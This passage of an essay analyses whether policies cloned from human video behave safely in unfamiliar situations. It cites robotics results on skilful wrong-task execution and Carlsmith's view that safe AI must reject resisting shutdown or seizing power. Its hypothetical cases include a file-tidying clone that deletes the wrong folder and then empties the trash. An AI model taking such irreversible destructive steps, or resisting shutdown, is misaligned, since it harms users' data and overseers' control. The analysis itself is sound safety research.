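It also assumes that a policy stops acting skilfully and stops pursuing its goal at the same time. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against this from policies trained by imitation, in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They left each scene as it had been in training but asked the robot for a different object that it could see and reach. The table shows, as percentages, how often each policy went for the requested object, how often it went for the object it had usually picked up in that scene, and how often it completed the task with that usual object.

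| Policy | Went for requested object | Went for usual object | Completed task with usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The robots usually carried out the wrong task skillfully. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had found the same pattern. For example, a policy told to fetch the tomato sauce fetched the butter. FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learned to predict video, but this didn't help them follow the new request.

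The policies did respond to language. In one group of tasks, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut success from about 97% to 12% or less. Simple classifiers could also identify the newly requested object from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy, but that information rarely determined which object the arm went for.

Picking up the wrong bottle is usually harmless, but not if a robot always picks up the medicine when someone asks for juice. Jiang and colleagues showed that a cloned policy can act skillfully but do the wrong task, at least when the training data repeatedly pairs each scene with one task. They didn't test whether a policy can lose its restraint while remaining skilled, for example by no longer tending to leave other people's things alone.

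The evidence on this question comes from reinforcement learning, where a reward shapes the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, reports goal misgeneralization in simple grid worlds under a standard training method, and less of it when training focused on situations where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible performance. That remedy requires a reward and new practice situations, and recorded video provides neither. There seem to be no comparable experiments on pure imitators.

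A clone that handles unfamiliar situations skillfully makes fewer clumsy mistakes, but any error in its goal may have larger effects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if a policy plans with a biased idea of what is good, improving its predictions of the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### How human does a safe policy have to be?

The fourth premise may be stronger than safety requires. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce strange, inhuman drives that would be catastrophic in a powerful system. Carlsmith thinks an AI's drives may well turn out strange, but that this alone doesn't make it unsafe.

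His reason is that an AI needn't have goals that people would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme. It only needs to follow instructions, and reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. The second AI is a problem only if the two concepts differ in a situation that occurs in practice, and the difference does serious damage. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes no human would, but they can still be reliable enough to use on new pictures of cats.

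Carlsmith adds that rejecting bad options tolerates more error than optimizing does. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. If this filter is slightly wrong, a few bad options get through, but pursuing a slightly wrong goal to the extreme can have terrible results. He also argues that people who count an AI's strange behavior in new situations as evidence of danger should count its good behavior there as evidence of safety.

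This gives a weaker and more plausible version of the fourth premise, that the policy avoids catastrophic actions in unfamiliar situations even if it doesn't do what a person would. But it is hard to apply to a policy cloned from video, for three reasons.

Carlsmith bases much of his optimism on chatbots, which developers train further after the imitation stage, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. A pure clone gets no such training, so any restraint it has must come from the footage, where restraint is hard to see. A recording of someone walking past an unlocked car doesn't show whether they noticed they could steal something. The clone learns to walk past cars like that one, but it may not learn a rule against stealing that would also apply to an open cash register.

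A policy can also represent the right distinction without acting on it. Carlsmith expects that getting an AI to choose acceptable options will often be about as feasible as getting it to recognize cats. But Jiang and colleagues' robots failed to choose correctly even when the relevant information was easy to find inside the network, though their training did little to encourage using it.

Finally, his standard concerns situations where an AI could deliberately go rogue. It doesn't cover accidents, which are the more immediate worry with a cloned driver.

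Strange motivations make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI to reject power over people when its drives are strange. An AI that could destroy the world would also need to be far more reliable than an image classifier.

### A cloned driver on the shoulder

Suppose a policy cloned from dashcam video is driving at 30 meters per second (about 67 mph) and lets the car point one degree too far to the right. The car drifts sideways at about half a meter per second, so it takes almost six seconds to cross a shoulder three meters wide. At 25 images per second, the policy makes about 140 steering decisions in that time, and a few good ones would bring the car back.

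The first two premises hold well enough here, because careful drivers behave within a limited range and the clone may match them closely in the middle of the lane. The third premise fails gradually, because each image is only slightly less familiar than the one before.

A person who drifted onto the shoulder would notice the rumble strip, understand what had happened, and ease the car back. Dashcam footage doesn't record the vibration and contains few recoveries, so the clone might keep drifting or turn back too sharply. After the clumsy drift, it might also treat the shoulder as a narrow lane, with the white edge line as its left marking, and drive skillfully down the middle until it reached a parked truck.

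Cohen, Hutter and Nanda liken the usual assumption that a learner gets repeated attempts to giving a driver a new car after every crash. They note that the assumption doesn't hold for a driver with only one car. For lane keeping, developers can add the missing recovery data, so they don't have to rely on the clone to predict what a person would do.

### A game agent in a menu nobody filmed

If an update to a game adds a menu, a cloned policy could open it by accident. That single key press would take the policy from a familiar scene to one that appears in none of its training videos, even if it usually drifts from the human data slowly.

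A person would read the menu and look for a way to close it. The clone might keep pressing the walk and attack keys, much as the robot reached for a missing bottle, or it might do nothing, since people often sit still in front of a static screen. Its experience of other games would help if their menus close the same way. The published tests of video-trained game agents don't seem to cover this situation.

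How long the agent stays stuck depends on how it chooses its actions. Suppose one of 20 keys closes the menu and the others do nothing. An agent that presses keys at random, which a person wouldn't do, needs 20 presses on average, or one second at 20 presses per second. Another agent might always press the key it rates most likely. If that key does nothing, the screen doesn't change, so the agent may keep pressing it forever, as when Mario stood pressed against an obstacle.

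This case best fits the argument from incompetence, since the policy usually wastes only a few minutes. But the game limits the damage, not the policy. If the menu had a button that erased all saved progress or spent real money, a policy pressing buttons at random to find the exit could press that one.

### A computer clone that has deleted the wrong folder

A comment under *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* suggests that a model of a person's screen, inputs and computer audio might be a surprisingly powerful simulator of a human. Suppose such a clone is tidying files and has just deleted the wrong folder.

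The screen can look normal after the wrong folder is deleted. The folder is gone and the other files are in place, as in hundreds of recordings where someone deleted the right one. The third premise seems to hold, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar images would probably not flag the screen. The difference is what the person at the keyboard meant to do, which the screen may not show.

Some recordings will include people who delete the wrong folder and quickly restore it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one deletion in 200 is a mistake and that people undo 90% of their mistakes. People then undo 0.45% of all deletions. A clone that can't tell right deletions from wrong ones learns to undo the same share, more or less at random. It deletes and undoes as often as people do, but over 1,000 deletions with five mistakes, it leaves almost five uncorrected on average, about ten times the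 0.5 that people leave.

The next human-like step can make things worse. People who delete a folder on purpose often empty the trash afterwards. A clone is likely to do the same if it treats its own deletion as evidence that nobody needed the folder, as the slot-machine player did with its own choices. The clone then destroys the files through a series of ordinary actions, each of which someone in the recordings took on a similar screen.

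Learned recovery seems most likely if the clone has a long memory and the recordings include many slips. If the name of the right folder appeared on screen ten minutes earlier, a policy with access to that image could in principle notice the mismatch and respond as a person would. But the person may have heard the name over the phone instead, and Jiang and colleagues' results show that a policy can hold the relevant information without using it. *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that robot policies typically lack an explicit mechanism for monitoring how well a task is going, and adds a separate one on top of the policy. A similar check before the computer clone empties the trash could catch some mistakes, and a backup would limit the damage from the rest.
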